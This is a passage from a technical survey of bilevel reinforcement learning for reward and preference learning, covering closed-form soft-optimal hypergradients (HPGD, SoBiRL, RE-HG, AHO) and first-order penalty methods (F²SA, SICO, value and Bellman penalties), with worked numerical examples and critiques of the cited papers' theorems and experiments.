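where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. After adding damping, the program has to invert only a q by q matrix. The longer version of the paper, *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025), suggests that five columns are enough in practice. The convergence theorem, by contrast, asks for a number proportional to d/ε⁴, where d is the number of critic weights, and for small ε that is more columns than the Hessian has.

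Prakash and colleagues use a damping of 50, compared with 500 in earlier work on conjugate gradients for the same kind of problem. They note that most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero, and in those directions the program divides the gradient by 50. They also clip the result to prevent very large steps.

Prakash and colleagues compared BLPO with ordinary PPO on eight control tasks, using 15 random seeds and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. BLPO learned significantly better policies on the Walker2d and Hopper robots, needed fewer samples on two pendulum tasks, and otherwise matched PPO. It also did at least as well on every task as a version that used conjugate gradients, and took less time. But BLPO is slower than PPO, especially on simple tasks, so they recommend it when simulating the environment is slow enough to justify the extra computation.

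## Using the known form of the soft-optimal policy

Sevriukov and colleagues replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to estimate, but still have to solve a linear system with one equation for every policy weight. Entropy regularisation makes it possible to avoid that system because it gives the optimal policy a known formula. Differentiating this formula shows how each action probability responds to the reward.

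### The derivative of the soft-optimal policy

In logarithms, the soft-optimal policy is

log π*(a|s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ,

where V*(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. V*(s) is also the best expected return from state s, including the entropy bonus, so it links each state to the next one, s′:

Q*(s, a) = r_ν(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)].

Differentiating both definitions with respect to ν gives

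∇V*(s) = Σ_a π*(a|s) ∇Q*(s, a),

∇Q*(s, a) = ∇r_ν(s, a) + γ E[∇V*(s′)].

These are the usual equations for the value of a policy, with the reward gradient in place of the reward. Their solution is therefore a discounted sum along the policy's own trajectories:

∇Q*(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t ∇r_ν(s_t, a_t)], starting from s and a and then following π*.

∇V*(s) is the same sum with the first action also drawn from π*. The policy also changes with ν, but a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value, so the gradient has no term for that change.

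The response of the policy is then

∇ log π*(a|s) = (∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s)) / τ.

An action becomes more likely if raising ν helps it more than it helps the policy's average action. In PARL's hypergradient, the same quantity appears as the score multiplied by ∇θ*. Putting the new expression in its place gives the formula of Yang and colleagues for preference learning:

∇F(ν) = E[∇_ν ℓ] + (1/τ) E[ℓ · Σ (∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s))],

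where the sum runs over all the steps of both trajectories. A program can estimate everything in it by running the policy and backpropagating through the reward model.

In the worked example, only A's reward depends on ν, so ∇Q* is 1 for A and 0 for B, and ∇V* is 0.881, the probability of picking A. At τ = 0.5, as ν increases, the log-probability of A rises at a rate of (1 − 0.881)/0.5 = 0.238 and that of B falls at a rate of 0.881/0.5 = 1.762. The derivative of the loss is −0.7 × 0.238 + 0.3 × 1.762 = 0.36, as before. When a person compares two draws from the policy, these rates give the earlier indirect term of 0.026.

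### Where the inverse went

The Hessian formula computes how the policy's weights respond to the reward, then how the policy changes with those weights. The closed form lets us differentiate the action probabilities in each state directly with respect to the reward. This calculation doesn't involve the weights, so it doesn't depend on how many there are. It also avoids inverting the Hessian, which has no inverse for a softmax policy because some directions in weight space are flat.

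An inverse remains, but it comes from the environment's transitions. If P is the matrix of state-transition probabilities under π*, the derivative of V* across all states is (I − γP)⁻¹ times the average reward gradient in each state. This inverse equals the Neumann series I + γP + γ²P² + …, and each further step of a trajectory applies P once more, so running the policy sums the series without constructing P.

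The series also converges at a predictable speed. Yang and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of I − γP have magnitudes between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. At γ = 0.99, the terms after the first 460 steps contribute at most about 1% of the largest possible total. Neither bound depends on the temperature, whereas the condition number of the Hessian grew roughly like e^(1/τ).

In the low-temperature example, where τ = 0.1, the hypergradient is (p − 0.7)/0.1, where p is the probability of A. A batch of 1,000 samples that contains no B gives p = 1 and a hypergradient of 3.0, which is correct to two digits. The Hessian formula gave 0.33 from the same batch.

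The closed form still depends on the inner policy being close to optimal. When training stops early in the worked example, the closed form gives the same errors as the Fisher matrix. The two methods always give the same result for a softmax table, because the table has enough weights to express any response.

### HPGD: watching the follower's trajectories

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use this derivative for a leader who can't see how the follower learns. In their algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), the follower can train by any method, and the leader observes only trajectories from the resulting policy. The leader can also face many followers with different preferences, as a government does when it sets tax rates. Each update then samples one follower.

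Each update estimates ∇Q* − ∇V* by running the follower's policy from a chosen state and action. After each step, the run ends with probability 1 − γ. This random stopping replaces the discount factor, so finite runs cause no truncation bias. However, Kusaka and colleagues point out that HPGD and SoBiRL both need to visit the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

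Suppose the follower's policy differs from the optimal one by about δ. For T updates of step size α, Thoma and colleagues bound the expected squared hypergradient by a constant times

1/(αT) + δ + α.

The last term comes from sampling noise and vanishes if the leader can compute the hypergradient exactly. If α and δ both shrink like 1/√T, so does the whole bound, and reaching ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. Two standard solvers, soft value iteration and natural policy gradient, reach the required δ in on the order of log(1/δ) steps. Soft Q-learning, which learns from samples, needs about 1/δ² steps, so halving the policy error roughly quadruples the number of steps.

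If the leader also controls the follower's training, Thoma and colleagues can remove most of this extra work. They usually stop Q-learning early, but occasionally continue to a randomly chosen later checkpoint. When they continue, they take the difference between the hypergradient estimates at that checkpoint and the one before, and divide it by the probability of choosing that checkpoint. On average, these weighted differences equal the correction that a full run would make. A run that takes on the order of K·2^K steps then needs about K² on average. With K = 10, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240. The bias stays the same, but the variance grows in proportion to K.

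Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid of four rooms, where a follower walks to one of two goals and a third of its moves go in a random direction. The leader can place small penalties on the follower's moves to steer it through a marked cell, but the penalties it uses reduce its own reward. HPGD steered the follower through the cell on its way to the first goal. Two other methods did so only on its way to the second goal, where small penalties are enough. One of these methods calculated the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the environment. Thoma and colleagues attribute HPGD's advantage to its noisy updates helping it escape a local optimum.

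### SoBiRL and the Atari test

Yang and colleagues build three algorithms on the same identity. M-SoBiRL is for environments with known transition probabilities. In each round, it takes one gradient step from the previous solution to the system with I − γP instead of solving the system again. It also reuses the policy's Q-values from the previous round, so a constant number of inner steps per round is enough. The system has one equation per state, which limits the method to small problems. The test problem had ten states and five actions.

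SoBiRL needs no transition probabilities and estimates the discounted sums from trajectories. Its convergence proof assumes exact averages and an inner policy within a set distance of the optimum. Stoc-SoBiRL drops the assumption of exact averages. It adds momentum, which combines each new estimate with earlier ones to reduce noise, and assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. It needs about ε^−1.5 reward updates and ε^−3.5 samples, not counting the samples used to train the policy.

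The main experiments compared SoBiRL with four other methods on three Atari games and three simulated robots. The preference-based methods each received 3,000 pairs of 25-step segments, labelled according to the true score. All used soft actor-critic for the inner training. The table gives true returns, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Standard loop | Penalty method | HPGD | SoBiRL | Trained on true reward |
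|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 ± 433 | 6,798 ± 784 | 7,504 ± 1,864 | 8,460 ± 1,989 | 9,780 ± 1,877 |
| Seaquest | 562 ± 38 | 651 ± 25 | 728 ± 58 | 747 ± 16 | 891 ± 31 |
| Space Invaders | 484 ± 27 | 554 ± 33 | 602 ± 36 | 596 ± 24 | 784 ± 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 ± 424 | 4,023 ± 312 | 3,976 ± 476 | 4,284 ± 363 | 5,770 ± 765 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 ± 102 | 2,258 ± 128 | 2,488 ± 223 | 2,996 ± 97 | 4,553 ± 23 |
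| Hopper | 2,456 ± 458 | 2,799 ± 156 | 2,803 ± 355 | 2,812 ± 218 | 2,208 ± 18 |

SoBiRL beat the standard loop of Christiano and colleagues on every task, by 15% to 38%. Its lead over HPGD is clear only on Walker2d. Yang and colleagues describe it as on a par with training on the true reward. That description is generous, because training on the true reward did better on five of the six tasks, including Walker2d, where it did 52% better.

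The program they tested also differs from the formula. It keeps only the first term of each discounted sum, so it compares the reward gradient of the chosen action with the average over actions in the same state and leaves out all later steps. Suppose an agent must first choose between stopping, for no reward, and going on to the choice between A and B. With γ = 0.9, ν = 1 and τ = 0.5, it goes on 87% of the time, and raising ν to 1.1 increases this to 89%. The truncated formula predicts no change in this probability, because the immediate rewards for stopping and going on don't depend on ν. The program also stores labelled pairs in a buffer, so many of them come from earlier policies.

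Most surprisingly, SoBiRL's reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly on BeamRider, barely better than chance, while the standard loop's predicted about 85%. Yang and colleagues explain that the first part of the hypergradient fits the preferences, while the second searches for a reward that trains a better policy.

That explanation seems inconsistent with the outer loss, which measures only how well the reward model predicts preferences. The second part can reduce this loss only by changing which pairs the policy generates. A model that is right 54% of the time has probably not brought the loss far below 0.69, the loss from giving both options a 50% chance every time. The higher game scores are real, but they probably don't come from solving the bilevel problem better.

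### When the network can't represent the optimal policy

The proofs for HPGD and SoBiRL cover finite sets of states and actions, where a table can represent any policy. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so it may be unable to represent the soft-optimal policy.

Suppose the two-option policy must use one weight θ in two equally common situations. In the first, A earns ν as before, and in the second, both options earn nothing. At ν = 1 and τ = 0.5, the best compromise is θ = 1, and the policy picks A 73% of the time in both. The hypergradient is 0.031 whether the outer loss counts only choices in the first situation or only choices in the second. The closed form gives 0.062 for the first and zero for the second, as if each situation had its own weight. The Fisher matrix gives the correct value in both cases because it allows only policy changes that the shared weight can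 produce.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the theory to such networks and to continuous states and actions. It measures the mismatch with two numbers. The first bounds the difference in log-probability between the best policy the network can represent and the policy proportional to exp(Q/τ), and the second bounds the difference between the derivatives of these log-probabilities with respect to ν. The error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to their sum, and it is zero if the network can represent the soft-optimal policy.

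Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO) trains the policy by policy gradient with a critic. It then trains two more critics to predict the discounted sums of reward gradients, using the reward gradient in place of the reward. This avoids repeated runs from the same state, but each of these two critics has to output one number for every reward weight, so a reward model with a billion weights requires a billion outputs from each. Methods that use trajectories directly can instead combine the rewards into one weighted sum and backpropagate once.

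The table compares how the bounds grow as the target ε for the squared hypergradient shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Inner solver in the theory | Access to the environment | Reward updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPGD | Any that reaches error δ | Trajectories from chosen states | ε⁻² | No total given |
| M-SoBiRL | Soft Q-iteration, constant number of steps | Transition probabilities | ε⁻¹ | None |
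| SoBiRL | Policy mirror descent | Exact averages over trajectories | ε⁻¹ | No total given |
| Stoc-SoBiRL | Any that reaches the required accuracy | Simulator that starts anywhere | ε⁻¹·⁵ | ε⁻³·⁵, without policy training |
| AHO | Policy gradient with a critic | Trajectories | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻², with policy training |

At ε = 0.01, the last two sample counts are ten million and ten thousand, each times an unknown constant. Saxena and colleagues give the previous best bound, from a penalty method, as about ε⁻³, or a million. But AHO's bound also includes errors from the network's limits and the critic's approximation, which remain however many samples the program collects.

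AHO also relies on demanding assumptions. It never computes a Hessian, but its analysis requires the Hessian to be invertible at the inner optimum, which is not the case for ordinary tabular softmax policies. The analysis also assumes that the inner problem satisfies the PL condition with a fixed constant. Yang and colleagues note that, for this kind of problem, researchers have established only a version whose constant varies with the policy. The main text of the AHO paper reports no experiments, so the method's advantage is so far theoretical.

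### The price of the temperature

All these formulas divide by τ, which magnifies any error in the estimated sums. In the worked example, an error of 0.01 in the estimated probability of A changes the hypergradient by 0.02 at τ = 0.5, by 0.1 at τ = 0.1 and by 1 at τ = 0.01. For Stoc-SoBiRL, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the bias from cutting trajectories short that grows like 1/τ. Their bound on the variance grows like 1/τ² once the indirect term dominates, so in the worst case, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 can require 25 times as many samples. In the low-temperature example, however, the policy almost always picks A, so the estimate of its probability has very little noise.

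The learned reward is also right only for the temperature used to learn it. In the example, the best reward is ν ≈ 0.42 at τ = 0.5 but ν ≈ 0.085 at τ = 0.1. A policy trained at τ = 0.1 on the reward learned at τ = 0.5 picks A 99% of the time instead of 70%. This matters for the Atari experiments because soft actor-critic adjusted the temperature automatically during training, which changed the reward that solves the outer problem.

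Lowering τ brings the regularised problem closer to the original one but increases the factor 1/τ. Penalty methods can remove the regularisation. For language models, a whole response can count as a single action. Q* is then the reward, and the same closed form can be used to eliminate one of the two levels.

### A follower with an unknown reward

In preference learning, the program has access to the reward its policy trains on, because it created the reward model. A leader dealing with people or another company's software may not know the follower's reward. Kusaka and colleagues consider a leader who changes the follower's environment, for example by adjusting a building's insulation, and observes only how the follower then behaves.

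Let ν now stand for the leader's settings. The follower's reward doesn't depend on them, but the probabilities p_ν of moving between states do, so the derivative becomes

∇Q*(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^(t+1) V*(s_{t+1}) ∇ log p_ν(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)].

The leader knows how its settings change the transition probabilities, but V* also depends on the follower's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from the follower's trajectories, but different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, adding reward when the follower enters a room and subtracting the same amount when it leaves, adjusted for discounting, changes V* in that room, and therefore the hypergradient, without changing any of the follower's decisions.

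The leader's own updates help resolve this ambiguity, because each one puts the follower in a new environment while its reward stays the same. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that behaviour in sufficiently varied environments determines the whole reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. For example, if behaviour in one environment reveals only the sum of two weights, and behaviour in another only their difference, the two together determine both weights.

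Their method, Reward-Estimated Hypergradient (RE-HG), repeats these steps:

1. The follower trains in the current environment, and the leader records its trajectories.
2. The leader infers reward weights from the trajectories and combines them with the estimates from earlier rounds. It discards directions in which the data carry almost no information.
3. The leader computes the soft-optimal policy for the combined reward, simulates it, and estimates V* and the hypergradient.
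4. The leader updates its settings.

In the second step, Kusaka and colleagues find the uninformative directions from the eigenvalues of a feature covariance matrix. They set small eigenvalues to zero and the rest to one, which also prevents division by tiny numbers.

The first of three experiments tests whether the indirect term matters. The leader earns a reward when the follower moves from state 0 to state 1, while the follower wants to continue to state 2. The leader can force the follower back to state 0, but the follower then incurs a penalty and learns to avoid state 1. A leader that ignored the indirect term kept forcing the follower back until the follower stopped entering state 1. RE-HG learned to let the follower continue to state 2, as did a baseline that knew the follower's reward and the transition probabilities.

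In the second experiment, the leader set the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the follower controlled the heating and cooling. RE-HG did far better than a version that inferred the reward only once, whose gradients reached about 10⁷, compared with about 10 for RE-HG. It also outperformed the baseline with the exact hypergradient, though Kusaka and colleagues don't claim that their estimate was more accurate. The indirect term dominated the exact hypergradient, which reached about 1,000, and drove the baseline into a poor local optimum. The baseline still did worse than RE-HG after changes to its learning rate, gradient clipping or scaling down the indirect term.

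The third experiment was a control game in which leader and follower pulled the same system towards different targets. RE-HG performed about as well as the baseline, and its gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the baseline's in most rounds. The evidence is still limited, with three runs for each of the two games and five for the building. The theory also assumes that the follower has reached its optimum and that the leader knows the right features. RE-HG needs no access to the follower's reward, but the leader must have the transition probabilities or a simulator to work out how the follower would respond.

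## Penalty methods: comparing two policies in place of second derivatives

Unlike the closed-form methods, penalty methods don't need a known formula for the optimal policy or a network flexible enough to represent it. They train one policy on the reward alone and a second on the reward minus a small share of the outer loss, then compare how the two behave. As that share shrinks, the difference between the policies divided by the share approaches the hypergradient, so these methods can estimate it using only first derivatives.

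### Charging the policy for its shortfall

The bilevel problem insists that θ be optimal for the reward ν. A penalty method allows any θ but charges it for falling short of the inner optimum:

minimise over ν and θ: f(ν, θ) + λ (J(ν, θ*(ν)) − J(ν, θ)).

The bracket is zero when θ is optimal and positive otherwise, and the penalty weight λ determines how heavily a suboptimal θ is penalised. For a given ν, let θ_λ be the policy that minimises the whole expression, and let F_λ(ν) be the minimum value. Compared with the optimal policy, θ_λ has a slightly lower return but also a lower outer loss.

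Changing ν moves both θ* and θ_λ, but neither movement has a first-order effect on F_λ. The return has zero gradient in θ at θ*, and the whole expression has zero gradient in θ at θ_λ. Only the explicit dependence on ν is left:

∇F_λ(ν) = ∇_ν f(ν, θ_λ) + λ (∇_ν J(ν, θ*) − ∇_ν J(ν, θ_λ)).

The reward model affects the return only through the rewards, so ∇_ν J is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along a policy's trajectories. A program can run both policies, backpropagate through the reward model for each, and subtract one gradient from the other. Gradient descent then lowers the reward for behaviour more common under θ* and raises it for behaviour more common under θ_λ.

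In the worked example at ν = 1 and τ = 0.5, ∇_ν J is the probability of picking A, so the hypergradient estimate is λ times the difference between the two policies' probabilities of picking A. The first policy picks A 88.1% of the time. At λ = 10, the second picks it 85.3% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.28. At λ = 100, the second picks it 87.7% of the time, and the estimate is 0.35, compared with an exact hypergradient of 0.36.

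### Where the second derivatives went

A Taylor expansion explains why the estimate improves. At θ_λ the two pulls on the policy balance, so ∇_θ f = λ ∇_θ J. Since ∇_θ J is zero at θ*, close to that point it is approximately the Hessian times the distance from it:

∇_θ f ≈ λ (∇²_θθ J)(θ_λ − θ*), and therefore θ_λ − θ* ≈ (1/λ)(∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇_θ f.

The reward gradient of the return changes between the two policies by approximately the mixed Jacobian times the same distance. Multiplying by λ gives

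λ (∇_ν J(ν, θ*) − ∇_ν J(ν, θ_λ)) ≈ −(∇²_νθ J)(∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇_θ f,

which is the indirect term of the hypergradient.

The gap between the two policies is thus approximately v/λ, where v is the solution to the linear system that conjugate gradients and the Neumann series were used to solve. Training the second policy also solves that system. In the example, v is −3.44, so at λ = 100 the second weight should be 0.034 below the first. The actual difference is 0.033.

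No finite λ makes the estimate exact. At θ* the shortfall is flat, while the outer loss still has a slope of 0.181. A small step away from the optimum therefore always lowers the outer loss by more than it costs, however high the price. The size of the error depends heavily on the curvature, as the same example at a lower temperature demonstrates:

| Penalty weight λ | Estimate at τ = 0.5 | Estimate at τ = 0.1 |
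|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Exact hypergradient | 0.36 | 3.0 |

At τ = 0.1, the return is so flat around its optimum that even with a large penalty weight, the second policy can end up far from the first, where the Taylor expansion no longer holds. Penalty methods therefore still have trouble with flat returns, even though they avoid the Hessian.

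### Raising the penalty during training

Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, turned this reformulation into an algorithm with a convergence guarantee, for problems whose inner loss is strongly convex. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most C/λ, where C grows as the inner curvature shrinks. Their algorithm, F²SA, starts with a moderate λ and raises it in every round:

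1. Take one or more gradient steps on the inner problem, to follow θ*.
2. Take the same number of steps on the penalised problem, to follow θ_λ.
3. Update ν with the difference of the two gradients.
4. Increase λ.

A single step in each of the first two stages is enough, so nothing has to be trained to convergence between reward updates.

Choosing how fast to raise λ is difficult. A larger λ reduces the bias but magnifies any error in the two inner solutions, because the formula multiplies the difference between two nearly equal gradients by λ. In the worked example, raising λ from 10 to 100 cuts the bias from 0.08 to 0.01, but an error of 0.01 in one policy's weight then changes the estimate by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Kwon and colleagues find that the best balance keeps the inner errors proportional to 1/λ², so with noisy inner gradients, λ should grow only as the fourth root of one over the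 inner step size.

A large λ also makes the second problem stiff. The penalty multiplies the curvature of the inner objective by λ, so gradient descent on the penalised loss needs a proportionally smaller step size. Dividing that loss by λ restores the usual step size, but it also makes the outer loss's gradient so small that sampling noise can easily obscure it.

When both levels are noisy, F²SA needs on the order of ε^−3.5 samples to bring the squared hypergradient below ε, or ε^−2.5 with momentum. Without noise, it needs on the order of ε^−1.5 iterations. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees are no better than those of second-order methods, but they report that F²SA can outperform such methods at finding mislabelled images of handwritten digits.

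Later papers narrowed the gap. They bound the norm of the hypergradient, so their exponents are halved here to match the squared norm. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) reaches ε⁻³, against ε⁻² for the best methods that use Hessian-vector products. At ε = 0.01 that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants. But the Hessian-vector methods need a stronger assumption, that the Hessian can be sampled without bias and with bounded variance. For long trajectories, Hessian samples are so noisy that the first-order method could easily be faster.

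The 2023 method used nested loops and large batches to reach its rate. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same ε⁻³ rate with one loop and a constant number of samples per update. Its algorithm, SICO, averages the outer gradient over time and keeps the two inner solutions within a distance proportional to 1/λ of each other. If both solutions lag behind their targets in the same way, the error matters little because the subtraction cancels the part they share.

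Chen and colleagues also note that the curvature of F_λ in ν stays bounded as λ grows, so the outer step size need not shrink when the penalty is large. But their bound on the number of samples includes a factor of κ¹¹, where κ is a condition number, so making κ a hundred times larger multiplies the bound by 10²². Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic, but they give no reason to think that first-order methods avoid the difficulty of ill-conditioned inner problems.

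Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, prove that a first-order method needs on the order of ε^(−2−1/p) samples if the inner problem has p orders of smoothness, and their algorithm achieves this rate. At p = 1 the rate is ε⁻³. As p grows, finite differences can be more accurate, and the rate approaches the ε⁻² of second-order methods.

### Two policies cannot share a batch

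Chen and colleagues show that SICO also reaches ε⁻² if a small change in the inner solution changes the noise only a little. In supervised learning, a program can evaluate both inner gradients on the same batch of data. The two solutions are close together, so most of the noise appears in both gradients and cancels.

Each policy produces its own trajectories, so this cancellation is harder to arrange. Suppose a program draws one option from each policy in the worked example. The reward gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B, so at λ = 100 the estimate is 0 for 79% of pairs and 100 or −100 for the rest, with an average of 0.35. Reducing the standard error to 10% of that average takes about 1.7 million pairs. At λ = 10 it takes 29,000 pairs, but the answer is biased. The closed form needs only about 320 draws from a single policy.

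If both policies chose using the same random number, they would disagree only 0.35% of the time, and 28,000 pairs would be enough at λ = 100. In a longer task, sharing random numbers helps only until the first disagreement, after which the trajectories diverge. At τ = 0.1 and λ = 1,000,000, independent draws would require over a billion pairs, more than the 140 million samples needed for the Hessian.

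### Value and Bellman penalties

Shen and colleagues brought the penalty idea to reinforcement learning, where the inner return isn't concave. Their formulation allows any regularisation weight, including zero. They propose two ways to measure the shortfall. The value penalty, used so far, is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's own. The Bellman penalty measures, at each state, how much worse the policy's choice is than the best choice, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

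With an entropy bonus, the value penalty (the shortfall in return) and the Bellman penalty are both τ times an average KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy. They differ only in how they average over states. The value penalty weights each state by how often the policy visits it, with discounting, while the Bellman penalty uses a fixed distribution that covers every state. The two penalties are identical in the one-step example.

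The Bellman penalty's fixed weighting allows a smaller λ. Under the value penalty, λ times the shortfall cannot exceed what the policy gains in the outer loss. If that gain is bounded, keeping the shortfall below δ requires a λ on the order of 1/δ. The Bellman penalty grows at least as fast as the square of the distance between the policy and the optimal one, while the gain in the outer loss grows at most in proportion to that distance, so a λ on the order of 1/√δ is enough. For δ = 0.0001, that means 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

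Shen and colleagues prove that an approximate solution of the penalised problem is also an approximate solution of the bilevel one. Their algorithm updates ν and the second policy together, and trains the first policy in an inner loop. It needs on the order of λ/ε · log(λ²/ε) iterations, so a larger penalty weight λ slows training. They extend the method to an inner problem with two competing players, where the penalty measures how much the players could gain by changing strategy on their own.

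Their simulations cover leader-follower games, incentive design and preference learning. In the Atari and robot tests by Yang and colleagues, the penalty method usually beat the standard loop but trailed SoBiRL.

### What the PL condition has to do

Without strong convexity, proofs for penalty methods usually assume the PL condition, which PARL also assumes. This condition bounds the shortfall from the optimum by a multiple of the squared gradient norm and, unlike strong convexity, allows flat directions. It ensures that gradient steps on either policy close the gap to the optimum at a steady rate. When the penalised problem also satisfies it, F_λ is differentiable and its gradient stays close to the true gradient.

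*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition to work out how many samples are needed with neural-network policies in continuous environments. Each reward update trains both policies for K steps and then applies the penalty gradient. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε reward updates, with λ² set to 1/ε and batches of about 1/ε² samples. K grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, so the total is about ε⁻³ samples, or a million at ε = 0.01, before constants.

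Gaur and colleagues present this as an improvement on an earlier bound of ε⁻⁶ for general bilevel problems. Zeng and colleagues list the earlier result as ε⁻³, measured by the squared norm, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from a change in what ε measures. The extension to reinforcement learning, where gradient estimates are biased, is new.

One of those biases, the critic's approximation error, may be more harmful than the theorem suggests. It enters the final bound with no factor of λ, but it affects the two policy solutions, whose errors the formula multiplies by λ, so its contribution to the squared error should grow like λ². At ε = 0.01, that would make it a hundred times larger. The printed algorithm also departs from the analysis by giving every policy step a fixed length, while the proof covers ordinary gradient steps, which shrink near the optimum. Its reward update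 also has the opposite sign to the formula in the text, which would turn 0.28 into −0.28 in the worked example.

The experiments don't test the two-policy gradient in the theorem. Gaur and colleagues ran the Walker and Door Open tasks with 100 and 1,000 preference labels and report better learning curves than PEBBLE, but they simplified the program by dropping the second policy's return from the penalty, leaving only λ times the optimal return. In the worked example, this changes the gradient at λ = 10 from 0.28 to 8.8. The gradient also stays positive for every ν, so the reward for A would fall without end. Minimising the remaining term lowers the optimal return, although the term is described in the appendix as encouraging a high one.

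The PL condition is a strong assumption for policies. In the two-option problem, the ratio of squared gradient to shortfall near the optimum is 0.105 at τ = 0.5 and 0.000009 at τ = 0.1. Far from the optimum, the ratio goes to zero at any temperature, because the gradient vanishes as one option's probability approaches 1 but the shortfall doesn't. The condition therefore holds only among policies that keep every action's probability above some floor, and Gaur and colleagues assume such a floor.

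### One loop with five schedules

Zeng and colleagues drop the nested loops and let the temperature fall during training. Their method keeps a table of logits and a critic for each of the two policies. One iteration works as follows:

1. Each policy takes one action in its own copy of the environment. With probability 1 − γ, its trajectory restarts.
2. The reward parameters move against the gradient of f plus λ times the difference between the reward gradients at the two actions.
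3. Both policies take an actor-critic step on the reward plus the entropy bonus. The second policy's step also subtracts the gradient of f, divided by λ.
4. Each critic updates its estimate of the value of the state just visited.

Nothing here waits for anything else to converge. Instead, the reward changes more slowly than the policies, and the policies more slowly than the critics, so that each part sees the slower ones as nearly fixed. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence for the following schedules, where k is the iteration number:

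| Quantity | Fixed temperature | Falling temperature | Change by k = 1,000,000, falling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step size | k^(−2/3) | k^(−9/10) | 250,000 times smaller |
| Policy step size | k^(−1/2) | k^(−1/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Critic step size | k^(−1/2) | k^(−1/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Penalty weight λ | k^(1/6) | k^(3/20) | 8 times larger |
| Temperature τ | constant | k^(−1/20) | half |

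The policies and critics have the same exponent, so only their starting values keep them apart.

With a fixed temperature, the squared hypergradient falls as k^(−1/3), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ samples. This matches Gaur and colleagues' rate without the need to choose a target accuracy in advance, which nested loops require. It also improves on F²SA's ε^−3.5, even though the inner problem isn't strongly convex. With a falling temperature, the rate is k^(−1/10), or ε⁻¹⁰ samples. Halving the squared hypergradient then takes about a thousand times as many samples, compared with eight times as many at a fixed temperature.

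The bias accounts for the slower rate. Zeng and colleagues bound the error due to the penalty by a multiple of 1/(λτ²) for small τ, and the error due to the temperature by a multiple of τ. So λ has to grow faster than 1/τ² for the total to vanish. Under the schedules in the table, both errors shrink like k^(−1/20), so their squares shrink like k^(−1/10).

With the extra samples, Zeng and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the original problem, without an entropy bonus, which they describe as the first of its kind. The guarantee is of limited use because without the bonus the optimal policy changes only in jumps, and between jumps the indirect term is zero. If the outer loss in the two-option problem were the squared distance from 70%, every ν except zero would be a stationary point, including those that make the policy always pick B.

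The assumptions exclude this example, but they also exclude many other problems. Zeng and colleagues require the Hessian to be invertible at every temperature down to zero, but flat directions make it non-invertible for their own softmax tables. They justify their version of the PL condition, whose constant shrinks in proportion to τ, by assuming a fixed floor on action probabilities. As the temperature falls, however, the optimal policy usually becomes deterministic, so the probabilities of the other actions drop below any fixed floor. In the two-option problem, the fivefold drop in τ reduced the PL ratio by a factor of more than 10,000.

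Gradually lowering the temperature can still be a sensible way to search. While the temperature is high, the entropy bonus smooths the jumps in the outer loss, so the hypergradient points towards better rewards from some distance away. Lowering it later brings the solution closer to that of the problem people care about.

### Placing a goal and writing happy tweets

The first experiment by Zeng and colleagues fits this description. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid moves up, down, left or right, and loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from a goal. The outer problem is to choose where to put the goal. The outer loss rises as the goal moves away from the centre and falls as the agent's policy favours moving down and right. They gave the policy term enough weight that the best place for the goal is the bottom right corner.

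Here, the derivative of the reward with respect to the goal's position is twice the vector from the goal to the agent. To compute the penalty gradient, the program subtracts one policy's average of this derivative from the other's. The goal's position cancels, leaving twice the difference between the two agents' average positions. The second agent drifts further down and right because the outer loss favours those moves, so the goal moves that way too.

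The algorithm found the corner. Zeng and colleagues computed the outer loss of the original problem exactly and plotted it for several alternatives. Using only the direct term did not reach the minimum, as expected, because that term only moves the goal towards the centre. Another baseline estimated the policy's response by retraining it at slightly different rewards, which used many more samples. A nested-loop version of the same algorithm also learned more slowly. Two versions with a fixed temperature, one high and one low, ended with a worse outer loss than the version with a falling temperature. This is the best evidence for lowering the temperature, though the problem has only 100 states and two outer variables.

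The second experiment trained a language model to write cheerful tweets. Both the language model and the reward model were small four-layer transformers (the smallest GPT-2 had twelve layers). A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced human judges. It scored each text from −1 to 1, and the text with the higher score won the comparison. The average score of the generated text was also the measure of success.

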